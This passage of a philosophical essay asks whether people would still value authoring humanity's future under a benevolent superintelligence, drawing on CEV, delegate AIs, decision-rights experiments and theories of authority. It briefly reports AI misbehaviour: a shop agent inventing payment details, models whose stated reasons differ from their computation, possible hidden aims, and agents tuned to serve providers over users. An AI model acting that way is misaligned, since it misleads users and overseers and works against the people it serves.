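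A better defence of CEV is that it would produce a different future if people had different values, which isn't true of the plan people live under in the provided future. So *S*, the measure of how far humans set the course, might seem quite high under CEV.

But the future would depend much more on what people are like than on what they do. A woman who spends her life campaigning about Mars and a man with the same values who never campaigns could have the same influence on the forecast. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, joint authors have to take up a shared aim and play some part in carrying it out. Under CEV, only the imaginary people in the prediction do this.

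Similarly, when a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives may try to choose the treatment she would have chosen, and this respects her. If she is awake, they ask her, even if her husband could predict her answer perfectly. Defenders of CEV can reply that humanity is in no condition to answer, since it is badly informed and may have little time. That justifies acting on a prediction in an emergency, but once the danger has passed, there is much less reason to keep predicting people's answers when they could answer for themselves.

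Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will govern. Some of their objections are that present language models are opaque and make up plausible reasons for their outputs. Most of these faults are absent in the benevolent-AI case, but two of their other objections still apply.

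One is that the collective will is indeterminate, because different fair procedures can find different wills in the same people. Revel and Pénigaud illustrate this with seven voters and three unnamed options. Suppose the options are ways of governing the future:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Humans decide | Machine decides, humans can veto | Machine decides |
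| 2 | Machine decides, humans can veto | Machine decides | Humans decide |
| 1 | Machine decides | Machine decides, humans can veto | Humans decide |

If the option with the most first choices wins, humans decide, with four of the seven votes. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, the veto wins with 9 points, against 8 for human decision and 4 for the machine. Even a perfect prediction of all seven rankings would not settle which method to use. Real elections have this problem too, but voters can know the rules beforehand and campaign to change them. Under CEV, the programmers would choose an initial method, and the machine would use it to predict which method people would prefer.

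The other objection is that people would give the result too much authority. Revel and Pénigaud argue that legitimate power rests on consent that people can withhold, and that hardly anyone would feel qualified to resist a judgment thought to be superintelligent. They also value the gap between the people and anyone who claims to represent them, because it leaves room for dissent. If a machine stated exactly what the people wanted, its opponents would seem to be disagreeing with themselves. Indeed, Yudkowsky calls it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition.

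If a machine correctly predicts what we would decide, we still haven't made the decision ourselves, though the prediction may be enough for some people who want self-authorship. Someone who wants human values to shape the future could accept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but someone who wants humans to do the shaping could accept it only in an emergency or on terms that people had actually agreed to.

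Revel and Pénigaud would use such predictions as guides. In the system they propose, a language model would talk privately with each participant, offer facts and opposing arguments, and then summarise where everyone agreed and disagreed. Citizens could accept or reject the summary, which would not be binding. They concede that face-to-face assemblies have one advantage, because their members become a group and claim authorship of what they propose, while people who talk separately to a model do not form such a group.

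### Letting people do the reflecting

Arbital recommends CEV only for a later AI, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. In a note added there in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humans probably should not try to implement CEV at their present level of intelligence, even after long deliberation.

Living people could do the reflecting instead. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then take time to work out what future it wants. William MacAskill also discusses this period, known as the long reflection, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People and their descendants would do the arguing and choosing, so nobody would have to ask whether a machine's prediction counted as a decision.

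People engaged in a long reflection would still need a way to stop anyone from settling humanity's future early, such as by sending spacecraft to claim distant galaxies. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would require a government powerful enough to hold back change everywhere. A superintelligence could provide this protection instead. That would be close to what Yudkowsky told Atkins he wanted from CEV, a breathing space for humanity to grow up in. The arrangement would preserve self-authorship only if people could end it themselves.

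A long reflection might not produce agreement either. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right values, and they put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society well placed to reach an excellent future without having settled what that future is. If people are to bargain, it matters who has power during the reflection, because people with nothing to offer or withhold can't bargain. So even people who don't value authorship for its own sake would have a reason not to hand it over too soon.

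### Sending a delegate

Most people have little time to reflect, so they might send AI delegates to do it for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people can try this. An agent interviews its user and writes a document about the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may propose one of its own. A voting rule then picks the statement that best fits the agents' rankings. Users can correct anything at any time, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to have misrepresented them.

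When Low and colleagues wrote, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer documents about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

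The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic. But Low and colleagues suspect that the agents partly expressed what the underlying model tends to write anyway. If so, different users would have produced much the same result, and *S* would be low even though everyone had a delegate.

Users also rarely corrected their agents. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. A right to overrule a delegate does little for self-authorship if people stop checking what the delegate does.

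Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using two AI models as judges. The site's own method did best at representing the agents, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements that stay close to what everyone accepts tend to be vague. CEV might have the same problem, because extrapolated humans could all agree that people should "have a say" without agreeing whether that meant a veto, a vote or full control.

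They leave open whether deliberation by delegates can change the people it represents. Deliberation is supposed to do more than add up opinions, since people may change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. On the site, the agents do most of this exchange while their users are away, and under CEV the extrapolated people would do all of it. If the extrapolated people stopped wanting to author their own future after a thousand years of imagined argument, actual people would be told to live by a conclusion they had not reached, and might still want to decide for themselves.

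## Whether the wish is only distrust of AI

People might refuse to let an AI finish their reflection for them, or choose their future, only because they don't trust it. If distrust is the only reason they want to author their own future, that wish should disappear in the benevolent-AI case, where the superintelligence deserves their trust.

### What there is to distrust

The most obvious worry is that AI makes mistakes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a language-model agent ran a small shop for a month. It invented payment details, sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. AI has improved quickly, but a system that governed a civilisation could make mistakes far harder to correct than those made in running a shop.

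An AI might also have aims that nobody has noticed, and asking it would not settle whether it does. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Keswani and colleagues on whether AI should reason as its users do, cites evidence that the reasons language models give often differ from the computation that produced their answers.

Even an AI with no objectionable aims could do harm on behalf of its owners. Wheeler and colleagues note that a provider might tune a competent agent to serve the provider's commercial goals at the user's expense. A government could do much more harm with a system that everyone relied on.

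Finally, people may fear an arrangement they can't get out of. Tyrants have always died, and sometimes their successors were better, but an AI could stay in power indefinitely. This fear is reasonable even if the system works well now, since nobody can yet show how it would behave in fifty years.

The benevolent-AI case assumes away error, hidden aims and misuse. The fear of being locked in is harder to assume away. Nobody in this case needs a way out as insurance, but someone may still want one so that people can change their minds about where they are going even while everything is going well, which is already a wish for self-authorship.

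Opinion polls do not separate distrust of AI from the wish for self-authorship. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. Suppose three people told Pew they were concerned. One once got bad medical advice from a chatbot, another thinks technology companies have too much power, and the third would object to a flawless AI running the world even if nobody owned it. Only the third clearly wants self-authorship, but the poll counts all three alike. It could also miss people who want self-authorship, because someone can be excited about AI and still insist that humans decide whether to settle Mars.

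Wheeler and colleagues' own survey provides a little more evidence. They showed 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, nine tasks each from a set of 45 that an agent might take over, such as finding recipes and comforting people in distress. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. People who feared that handing over a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted it to do less, even after the researchers controlled for trust. So distrust is probably not the only thing that makes people hold back in their own lives. But someone who wants to keep doing fulfilling tasks, such as cooking, may not mind who decides humanity's course.

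Even a poll about a collective decision can leave the motive unclear. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2020) mentions an exit poll from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The most important reason leave voters gave was the principle that the UK should make decisions about the UK. That principle may express a wish for authorship, but a voter could also hold it because he thinks foreigners decide badly for Britain.

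### The slave of a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that good treatment is not enough to make someone free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose and nobody would stop him. Pettit calls this domination. He later added that people can't make themselves free by charming whoever has power over them into leaving them alone.

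The inhabitants of the provided future seem to be in the slave's position. A superintelligence treats them well and leaves their private lives alone, but they couldn't stop it from doing otherwise. If Pettit is right, they have a reason to object however well their lives go.

But people may dislike the kindly master mainly because a worse one could replace him. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855) that a slave with a bad master hopes for a good one, while a slave with a good master wants to be his own. His remark suggests that the wish for freedom outlasts bad treatment, but the wish could come from caution as well as from valuing freedom for its own sake. A good master could die or fall into debt, and his heirs or creditors could then divide up the people he owned. Douglass had been through such a division himself. Caution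 alone would give anyone in that position good reason to want to be free of even the best master.

To tell which it is, we have to imagine a master who can't turn cruel, die or sell anyone. On Pettit's account the slave is still unfree, because domination depends on what the master has the power to do, however unlikely he is to do it. The philosopher Matthew Kramer disagrees, and imagines a gentle giant who could subdue his neighbors but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks that if the giant is almost certain not to interfere, he takes almost no freedom from anyone. Thomas Simpson objected to Pettit's view in 2017 that enough people acting together could overpower any individual in any society, so if unused power were enough to make others unfree, nobody would ever be free.

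Most people would probably agree with Kramer about the giant but still feel that something is wrong with the permanently kind master. The difference may be that the master *owns* the slave. Slavery combines the danger of cruelty with a degraded status and the lack of any say. People who recoil from the example may be reacting to any of these, since it wasn't designed to separate them. Someone who objects to the slave's status is closer to Kolodny's complaint about social equality than to the wish for self-authorship.

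Domination and the lack of self-authorship can also occur separately. Suppose a superintelligence worked out humanity's course, put it into effect so that nobody could change it, and then shut down for good. Nobody would have a master any more, but people who wanted humanity to choose its course would be no happier. Now suppose a superintelligence could take over at any moment but never does, so humans make all the decisions. Pettit would call those people dominated, although *S*, the measure of how far humans set the course, would be close to 1. So his argument gives people a reason to resent an unchecked ruler, which is different from a reason to want to author the future.

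### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure whether people value deciding for its own sake. The best-known experiment, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), found that a large majority of participants did.

Participants play in pairs. One, the principal, starts with the right to make a decision and can pass it to the other, the agent. Whoever ends up with the right chooses one of two projects and pays for effort, which sets the chance of success. An effort of 60, for example, gives a 60% chance. In most rounds the principal earns more from one project and the agent from the other. The principal names the lowest effort at which she would hand over the decision, and she loses the right only if the agent has already committed to at least that much. She therefore doesn't have to trust the agent to try hard.

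In one round, the principal earns 220 points if her own favoured project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of *E* gives an *E*% chance of success and costs whoever makes it 0.01*E*² points. Her best effort is 60, which earns her an average of 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. If an agent takes over and makes an effort of 40, her average is also 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136, because the agent bears the cost of the effort. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should accept any agent who offers 40 or more. If she demands 60, she turns away agents who would have earned her an average of almost 154 points.

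A principal could demand a lot before delegating because she dislikes risk. Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, one with the payoffs of keeping the decision and one with the payoffs of delegating at her minimum. Later they asked what sure sum she would accept in place of each, without telling her where the lotteries came from. By naming her minimum, she had implied that keeping the decision and delegating it were equally good. If she then valued the delegation lottery more, the difference was what she had been giving up to stay in charge. The difference averaged 16.7%, and it averaged 17.0% when Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter repeated the experiment in Cologne for *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020).

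In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants had a simpler choice. They could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. The researchers separately asked them how likely they thought each outcome was. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but if they had wanted only money, those beliefs would have led them to do so 56.4% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Distrust of the partner does not easily explain this, since the calculation already includes each person's estimate of the partner's ability.

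### What they are paying for

A person can want control without wanting authorship. To find out why people value control, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated Bartling and colleagues' experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan. Some principals faced a human agent, some faced a computer program acting for a human who only received the money, and some faced a program with nobody behind it. Principals in the last group couldn't have been trying to escape another person's control or to have power over anyone. If they still paid to keep the decision, they presumably wanted to carry out their own choice.

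Principals did pay to avoid being overruled, even though a program rather than a person would have overruled them. This motive was worth about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues had expected the wish for power and the wish to be independent of other people to matter too, but neither added significantly to it. This suggests that removing every human owner from a superintelligence would not remove the whole objection. However, the program was not wise. It chose its effort at random, and only the minimum that principals had set protected them from its worst choices. The motive also concerns a person's own decisions, whereas in the self-authored future most people would see humanity carry out decisions that were not their own.

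People may also want to stay in charge because they mistakenly believe that a gamble goes better when they choose it themselves. Ideal reflection would correct that belief, but the belief doesn't seem to explain the results. Ferreira and colleagues controlled for it statistically, and Buffat and colleagues found that it was unrelated to how much people would give up to stay in charge.

Lübbecke and Schnedler test authorship most directly, because in their experiment the result can't change. Participants solved a logic puzzle, and another participant could then replace a correct solution with an identical one. About a fifth of those who had solved the puzzle refused the replacement, even though refusing cost money. They were willing to pay €2.10 on average, around a quarter of their bonus.

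Some people refused help because they wanted the would-be helper to know they had refused it. When he would find out, about 25% refused, whether or not he would also learn that they had solved the puzzle correctly, so they were not trying to prove their competence. When he would learn only whether the solution was correct, about 14% refused, which was still more than careless mistakes would explain. Lübbecke and Schnedler conclude that these people preferred to have produced the solution themselves.

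This is good evidence that some people's *w*, the weight they give to authorship, is above zero even when they have nothing to fear. But roughly four in five took the help. Solving a puzzle is also a personal achievement, and someone who takes pride in solving one may not care whether humanity or a machine solves humanity's problems.

Buffat and colleagues come closest to testing a collective decision. Besides testing individuals, they had 30 pairs of people act as principals, each pair discussing its choices by chat until both members agreed. On average, the pairs gave up 17.6% to stay in charge, about as much as individuals did. But the 21 pairs in which both members were content with how they had made decisions gave up only 8.6%. The other nine, in which at least one member had felt excluded or had given up arguing, gave up 38.7%.

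People who had reflected ideally together might resemble the contented pairs, which in four of the ten rounds placed no measurable value on keeping the decision. That would support the view that the wish fades. Humanity at present looks more like the other nine pairs. The comparison is weak evidence, because there were few pairs and the researchers sorted them afterwards by questionnaire. Members who barely talked may also have set their minimums carelessly, and a minimum set too high by mistake looks the same as an attachment to control.

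### When the helper is a machine

Before 2025, most research on people's reluctance to rely on machines concerned forecasts and advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if it still outperformed humans. They called this algorithm aversion. But other researchers later found that people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. People relied on algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective, and they resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them. All of this reluctance could be distrust, justified or not. Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that people accepted a superior algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. That might show a wish to take part, but people may have thought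 their adjustments improved the forecasts.

Later experiments let people work alongside an AI or hand it a whole task. In McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), *Controllable Complementarity*, 116 people played a cooking game with AI partners. They could tell one partner to favour or avoid certain jobs. A second had fixed settings that they could see, and a third had hidden settings. For the final round, players tended to choose the partner they could instruct. They also rated it more effective and enjoyable than the partner with visible fixed settings, though no more predictable. McDonald and Gonzalez controlled for performance only statistically, by adjusting for scores, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment in which the partners performed equally well.

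In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people and AI partners caught moving targets for a joint score. One partner ignored the human and went after the most points it could get. Teams with this partner did about as well as any others, but players preferred it in only 20% of comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when plentiful. Neither the human's score nor the AI's predicted which partner people chose. They preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, which suggests they wanted to contribute. A superintelligence could satisfy that wish by leaving people plenty of useful things to do, without giving them any say in humanity's course.

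In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied bargaining, where one person's choices affect what others can get. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser suggested offers, in another an AI commented on offers people had drafted, and in a third an AI delegate could trade for them. 44% of participants liked the adviser best and 19% the delegate, yet groups earned significantly more only with the delegate. With the other two, people often changed or ignored good suggestions. But the researchers did not tell participants how strong the AI was, so they can't rule out ordinary distrust.

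Keswani and colleagues did tell people to assume that the AIs they were comparing were equally accurate. They described three kinds of AI to 150 participants in the United States. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them truthfully but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign, and one explained them truthfully and reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third.

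That question is very easy to say yes to, since one situation is enough. When the researchers asked about 16 particular uses, a statistically clear majority chose the human-like AI in only five, including moral advice, bail and military targeting. Two systems with the same average accuracy can also make different mistakes, and people may expect a foreign-seeming mind to make worse ones.

Wanting an AI to reason like a human is different from wanting humans to rule. A superintelligence could reason as humans do and still choose the whole future itself. In decisions about self-driving cars and the allocation of donor kidneys, participants in *Position* ranked a human-like AI that nobody could modify above one that seemed foreign but that people could modify. In those cases they seem to have cared more about how the AI thought than about being able to correct it, which is slight evidence against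 the idea that they mainly wanted control.

### A study that would separate the explanations

These experiments make it unlikely that distrust fully explains why people want individual control. They are much weaker evidence about whether people want humanity to control its future. Participants mostly made choices alone or in very small groups, with about the price of a dinner at stake. Such low stakes could make the wish for control look stronger or weaker than it is. People may give up two euros for a principle they would abandon if more money were at stake, but they may also care far more about who decides the future of their species than about who solves a puzzle. Participants who were told that an AI was reliable also may not have believed it.

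A better study would use a collective decision and independently vary how reliable an AI is and whether it decides or only advises. Suppose researchers gave each of 200 housing cooperatives €2,000 to improve a shared courtyard. Half would get an AI planner with a mixed record. The other half would get one whose earlier plans residents had always rated at least as highly as plans people made themselves, along with a promise of compensation if the new plan turned out worse. Within each half, the AI would decide for some cooperatives and advise the others, which would then vote.

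Each household would say how much cash it would accept in place of the finished plan, and the researchers would carry out a few of these exchanges so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The value of authorship is how much more households want for a plan that their cooperative chose than for one that the AI chose. The explanations predict different results, shown here with invented figures:

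| Extra value of a plan the cooperative chose | If people only distrust AI | If they only value authorship | If both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the unreliable AI | €40 | €15 | €55 |
| With the reliable AI | €0 | €15 | €15 |

The researchers should not promise the same plan whoever decides, because the vote would then change nothing and the cooperative would not be the plan's author. They can only make the plans about equally good. To find out who believed the AI was reliable, they could let residents bet on how its plan would score. Residents who bet against it would still distrust the AI, whatever the researchers had told them.

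Three additions would make the study a better test of the wish for self-authorship. In some cooperatives, a respected committee from another town could decide instead of the AI. If residents minded that just as much, their objection would not be to machines. The researchers could also take the vote away from a few residents at random while their neighbours kept it. If those residents still valued the plan more when the cooperative had chosen it, this would show that people can care about a group's authorship without having a share in it. Finally, the researchers could vary the size of the cooperatives. If the extra €15 appeared among ten households but not among five hundred, people would probably be attached to their own influence, and it would be hard to believe that they would pay much for authorship shared by eight billion people.

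## Whether everyday delegation contradicts the wish

A person who would pay to keep control of one decision still delegates dozens of others. She takes the pills her doctor prescribes, lets a pilot land her plane, and follows her navigation software's directions. A central bank influences the interest rate on her mortgage, and a court can strike down a law she voted for. She doesn't feel that any of this takes something from her. If she then objects to letting a superintelligence decide, even though it would decide better than all of these, her objection looks arbitrary, and ideal reflection should remove arbitrary preferences.

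Some people do resent unelected judges and central bankers. But hardly anyone resents pilots, so the charge of inconsistency needs an answer.

### Making judgments and principles agree

The judgment that passengers lose nothing when a pilot decides how to land conflicts with the judgment that the inhabitants of the provided future lose something when a superintelligence decides humanity's course. The simple principle that people lose nothing when a trustworthy and more capable agent decides for them would explain the judgment about pilots, but it contradicts the one about the provided future.

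The usual way to resolve such conflicts is to adjust judgments and principles until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. In Rawls's procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person first sets aside any judgments she is unsure of. She may later revise even her firmest convictions, which are only "provisional fixed points".

She could restore consistency by dropping the wish for self-authorship, keeping the simple principle and treating her unease about the provided future as a mistake. She could instead delegate less, deciding she has been too relaxed about doctors and banks. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff went far in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), he thought that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, so she may never do something merely because an authority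 commands it. Few people would want to live like that. Her third option is to find a relevant difference between the pilot and the superintelligence, and replace the simple principle with one that fits both judgments.

Adding "unless the agent is a superintelligence" is too easy an answer on its own. The philosopher Norman Daniels, developing an idea of Rawls's, distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, people match principles to their initial judgments and change those judgments only slightly, so the added exception might pass. In the wide form, they have to test it against rival principles and against background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Daniels required those theories to have some independent support. If someone believes a theory of human dignity only because the provided future seems to lack something, the theory adds no support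 for that judgment. Judgments about everyday delegation are useful here because people formed them without superintelligence in mind.

Critics such as Brandt object that the method may only make prejudices coherent, since people can be confident and consistent and still be wrong. A Victorian who accepted women as nurses but not as surgeons could have found a principle that fit both judgments. Even expertise may not help much, since Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Someone might therefore feel relaxed about the superintelligence after thinking about pilots, but worry about both if they considered the superintelligence first.

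Defenders reply that wide reflection includes these criticisms. The Victorian would have to consider how well women operate and where he got his conviction, and a careful person can consider the cases in both orders. Critics object that a method that absorbs every objection is empty. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this, but points out that the method forbids people to decide in advance that any class of judgments is exempt from review or excluded from consideration. So neither "only outcomes matter" nor "humans must decide" can be a fixed starting point. Scanlon also denies that reaching equilibrium is enough to justify a view. When two people reach different conclusions, he would have them go back to the point where they first disagreed and ask who judged better there.

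Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology", and *Rawls’ Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts his partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. The psychological reading suits the question of what people *would* want after reflection, so it matters whether they would accept a proposed difference between pilots and superintelligence once they had examined it.

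### Why knowing best is not enough

The simple principle assumes that skill entitles someone to power, without explaining why. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls this the expert/boss fallacy and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

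Several examples of everyday delegation involve consent or only advice, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. A passenger consents by buying a ticket, and a driver can ignore navigation software. Philosophers distinguish a theoretical authority, whose judgment gives people a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directive gives them a reason to act. A superintelligence that only offered advice would be a theoretical authority, and humanity could listen to it and still author its own future. Central banks and courts are harder cases, since most people never consented to either.

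In a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound, Estlund used the same argument against giving economists extra votes. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* and said that some bosses are legitimate, but not merely because they know best. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

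Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every qualified point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though crazy and vicious ones don't. So even if the pope knows God's will, that doesn't entitle him to rule atheists. Estlund conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would pass this test, because reasonable people could always doubt that the supposed experts were wiser.

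In the benevolent-AI case, however, everyone knows the superintelligence is trustworthy, so that doubt is gone. Estlund also thinks people can come under an authority without consenting if refusing would be wrong. Refusing a superintelligence that would prevent 600,000 deaths a year might well be wrong. His argument therefore supports human rule while people can reasonably doubt the superintelligence, but supports it much less once they can't. Someone could still object that authorship is valuable in itself, but would need a different argument to show it.

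Raz's *The Problem of Authority* asks more generally what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities must serve the people they direct. Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) sets out three conditions. People must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. The authority must base its directives on those reasons. And acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself.

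A pilot meets all three conditions. The passenger wants to reach Lisbon safely, the pilot's decisions serve that aim, and the passenger's life would be no better if she landed the plane herself. A matchmaker who always picked the ideal husband might still have no authority to assign husbands, because many people think that choosing a spouse is part of a marriage's value. The superintelligence could meet the first two conditions on almost any subject. Whether it meets the third depends on whether setting humanity's course is more like landing a plane or choosing a spouse.

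Raz's reason for letting people decide some things themselves is that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world". By taking up projects and commitments, they make some things valuable for them that weren't before. A similar argument could apply to humanity. Suppose settling Mars and leaving it alone would be equally good. If people decided together to settle it, they would gain a new reason to care about the project. The superintelligence could not have chosen settlement for that reason, because it didn't exist until people decided. But authorities often decide matters on which nobody has a prior preference, such as which side of the road to drive on, and people don't feel any loss. The argument works only if committing themselves to Mars is worth more to people than having a convenient answer.

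### Six possible differences

A relevant difference must distinguish the superintelligence from the pilots and banks that people accept, and it must still matter when people have nothing to fear from the superintelligence.

A single superintelligence would differ from human experts in having no equals. A patient can get a second opinion, and economists regularly criticise central banks. But people want rival experts mainly to catch mistakes and lies, and in the benevolent-AI case there are no mistakes or lies worth catching.

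*Intelligibility.* Nobody could follow all the superintelligence's reasoning, but few passengers can follow a pilot's either. In his later work, Raz said that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it. Passengers can know that a pilot's authority is legitimate from licences and safety records, without understanding how planes fly, but they do have to understand where the plane is going.

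People who delegate decisions can often contest them, as when passengers complain to an airline or members of parliament question the head of a central bank. The inhabitants of the provided future can complain too, and the superintelligence often fixes problems in their own lives. But it could also listen patiently to their views about Mars without changing its plan. A right to contest the plan would give them authorship only if using that right could change the plan.

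*Scope.* The pilot decides a few matters for a few hours. A workplace manager can tell employees which task to do first, but an employee may still refuse a dangerous or immoral one. The superintelligence has power over every large matter. Even if each narrow delegation is harmless, a thousand of them together may not be, just as a man who can afford any one thing in a shop may not be able to afford all of it. People can hand over any single function and still direct the rest, but if they keep handing over functions, eventually nothing remains for them to direct. Kulveit and colleagues fear that firms and governments will reach that point one function at a time.

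*Taking the power back.* Passengers accept that they can't dismiss a pilot mid-flight, so people evidently don't need to be able to revoke every delegation at every moment. But passengers know the flight will end. The superintelligence's rule has no such end, so people who changed their minds about the future they wanted would need a way to take the power back.

*Who sets the ends.* Suppose a passenger has booked a flight to Lisbon, but the pilot knows she would enjoy Oslo more and flies her there instead. Even if she has a wonderful week, most people would think he had exceeded his job. Part of the complaint is that he broke an agreement, so suppose instead that her ticket let the pilot choose whichever destination he thought best. Many people would enjoy that as a surprise holiday, which shows that they can give up a choice of ends without minding, but they choose to give it up, and only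 for a week. A monk who vows obedience gives up much more, and he usually regards this as a sacrifice, which it could hardly be if the choice had been worth nothing to him.

### Four delegations compared

Central banking is a good example of people keeping control of a goal while delegating how to meet it. Since 1997 the British government has set the inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why. Parliament could end the arrangement with an ordinary law.

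Even so, the central bank chooses some of the goals itself. A higher interest rate may protect savers but put builders out of work, and a single inflation target doesn't determine how much unemployment to accept in order to protect savings. The US Congress asks the Federal Reserve for both stable prices and maximum employment, but the Federal Reserve itself adopted the 2% inflation target in 2012.

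A constitutional court has more influence over ends. The people or their representatives adopt a text that promises equality, and judges decide what equality requires. But judges publish their reasons and generally wait for someone to bring a case, and a constitutional amendment can overrule them, though this may take years. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the country reversed the decision by amendment in 1913.

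The table gives rough scores for how much people keep under each arrangement, where 2 means most, 1 means some, and 0 means little or none.

| What people keep | Pilot | Central bank | Constitutional court | Superintelligence in the provided future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the ends | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Taking the power back | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control of most other matters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
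| Rival experts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Enough understanding to judge it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A right to contest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows don't matter equally, so adding up the columns would be misleading. The superintelligence scores no worse than a pilot on understanding and contesting, so those two rows can't explain why people accept delegating to a pilot but not to a superintelligence. It scores worse on rival experts, but they matter mostly as protection against error. The remaining possible explanations are setting the ends, taking the power back and keeping control of other matters.

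A superintelligence could score much better than this. If a legislature set its aims, limited its powers and renewed them every ten years, it would resemble a very capable central bank. Someone who accepts the Bank of England would have little reason to object to such an AI, at least if it were benevolent. So the charge of inconsistency succeeds against anyone who wants humans to make every important decision themselves.

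### Setting the ends and keeping the last word

The narrower wish that remains is for humanity to set its own ends and keep the final say over who pursues them. It rests on the principle that people lose nothing when a trustworthy and more capable agent chooses the means to ends they have set and can change. This principle fits the judgments about both the pilot and the provided future. It also treats humans and machines alike, since it permits an AI to choose means and counts against a council of wise humans choosing everybody's ends.

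Another case from ordinary politics gives the principle some independent support. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour by force and then governs it justly. Many people feel that this rule is still illegitimate. One reply is that real annexations bring violence and injustice, so people may be reacting to those. Anna Stilz, another philosopher, thinks the annexed people would lack something even under just rule, because people have an interest in institutions that reflect their own judgments and priorities.

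The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this interest might at best break a tie between equally justified institutions. Raz gives collective attachments a similarly small role. According to Kirby, he lets the value of loyalty and community that people achieve through consent tip the balance for a regime that only just falls short. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, replies that sound outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. But a tie-breaker is enough to make *w*, the weight given to authorship, greater than zero, since the self-authored and provided futures are tied on everything else.

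Setting humanity's ends would be harder than setting an inflation target. A superintelligence told to keep people healthy and free would still have almost everything to decide, so people would need to keep making decisions as questions came up. According to Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, people could decide whether to use AI for a given purpose, what data and objectives to train it on, which values it should follow, and what standards it must meet before anyone uses it. A system that moved to a new purpose would need fresh permission. People usually couldn't vote while it was running, so they would have to agree on general principles for it to apply.

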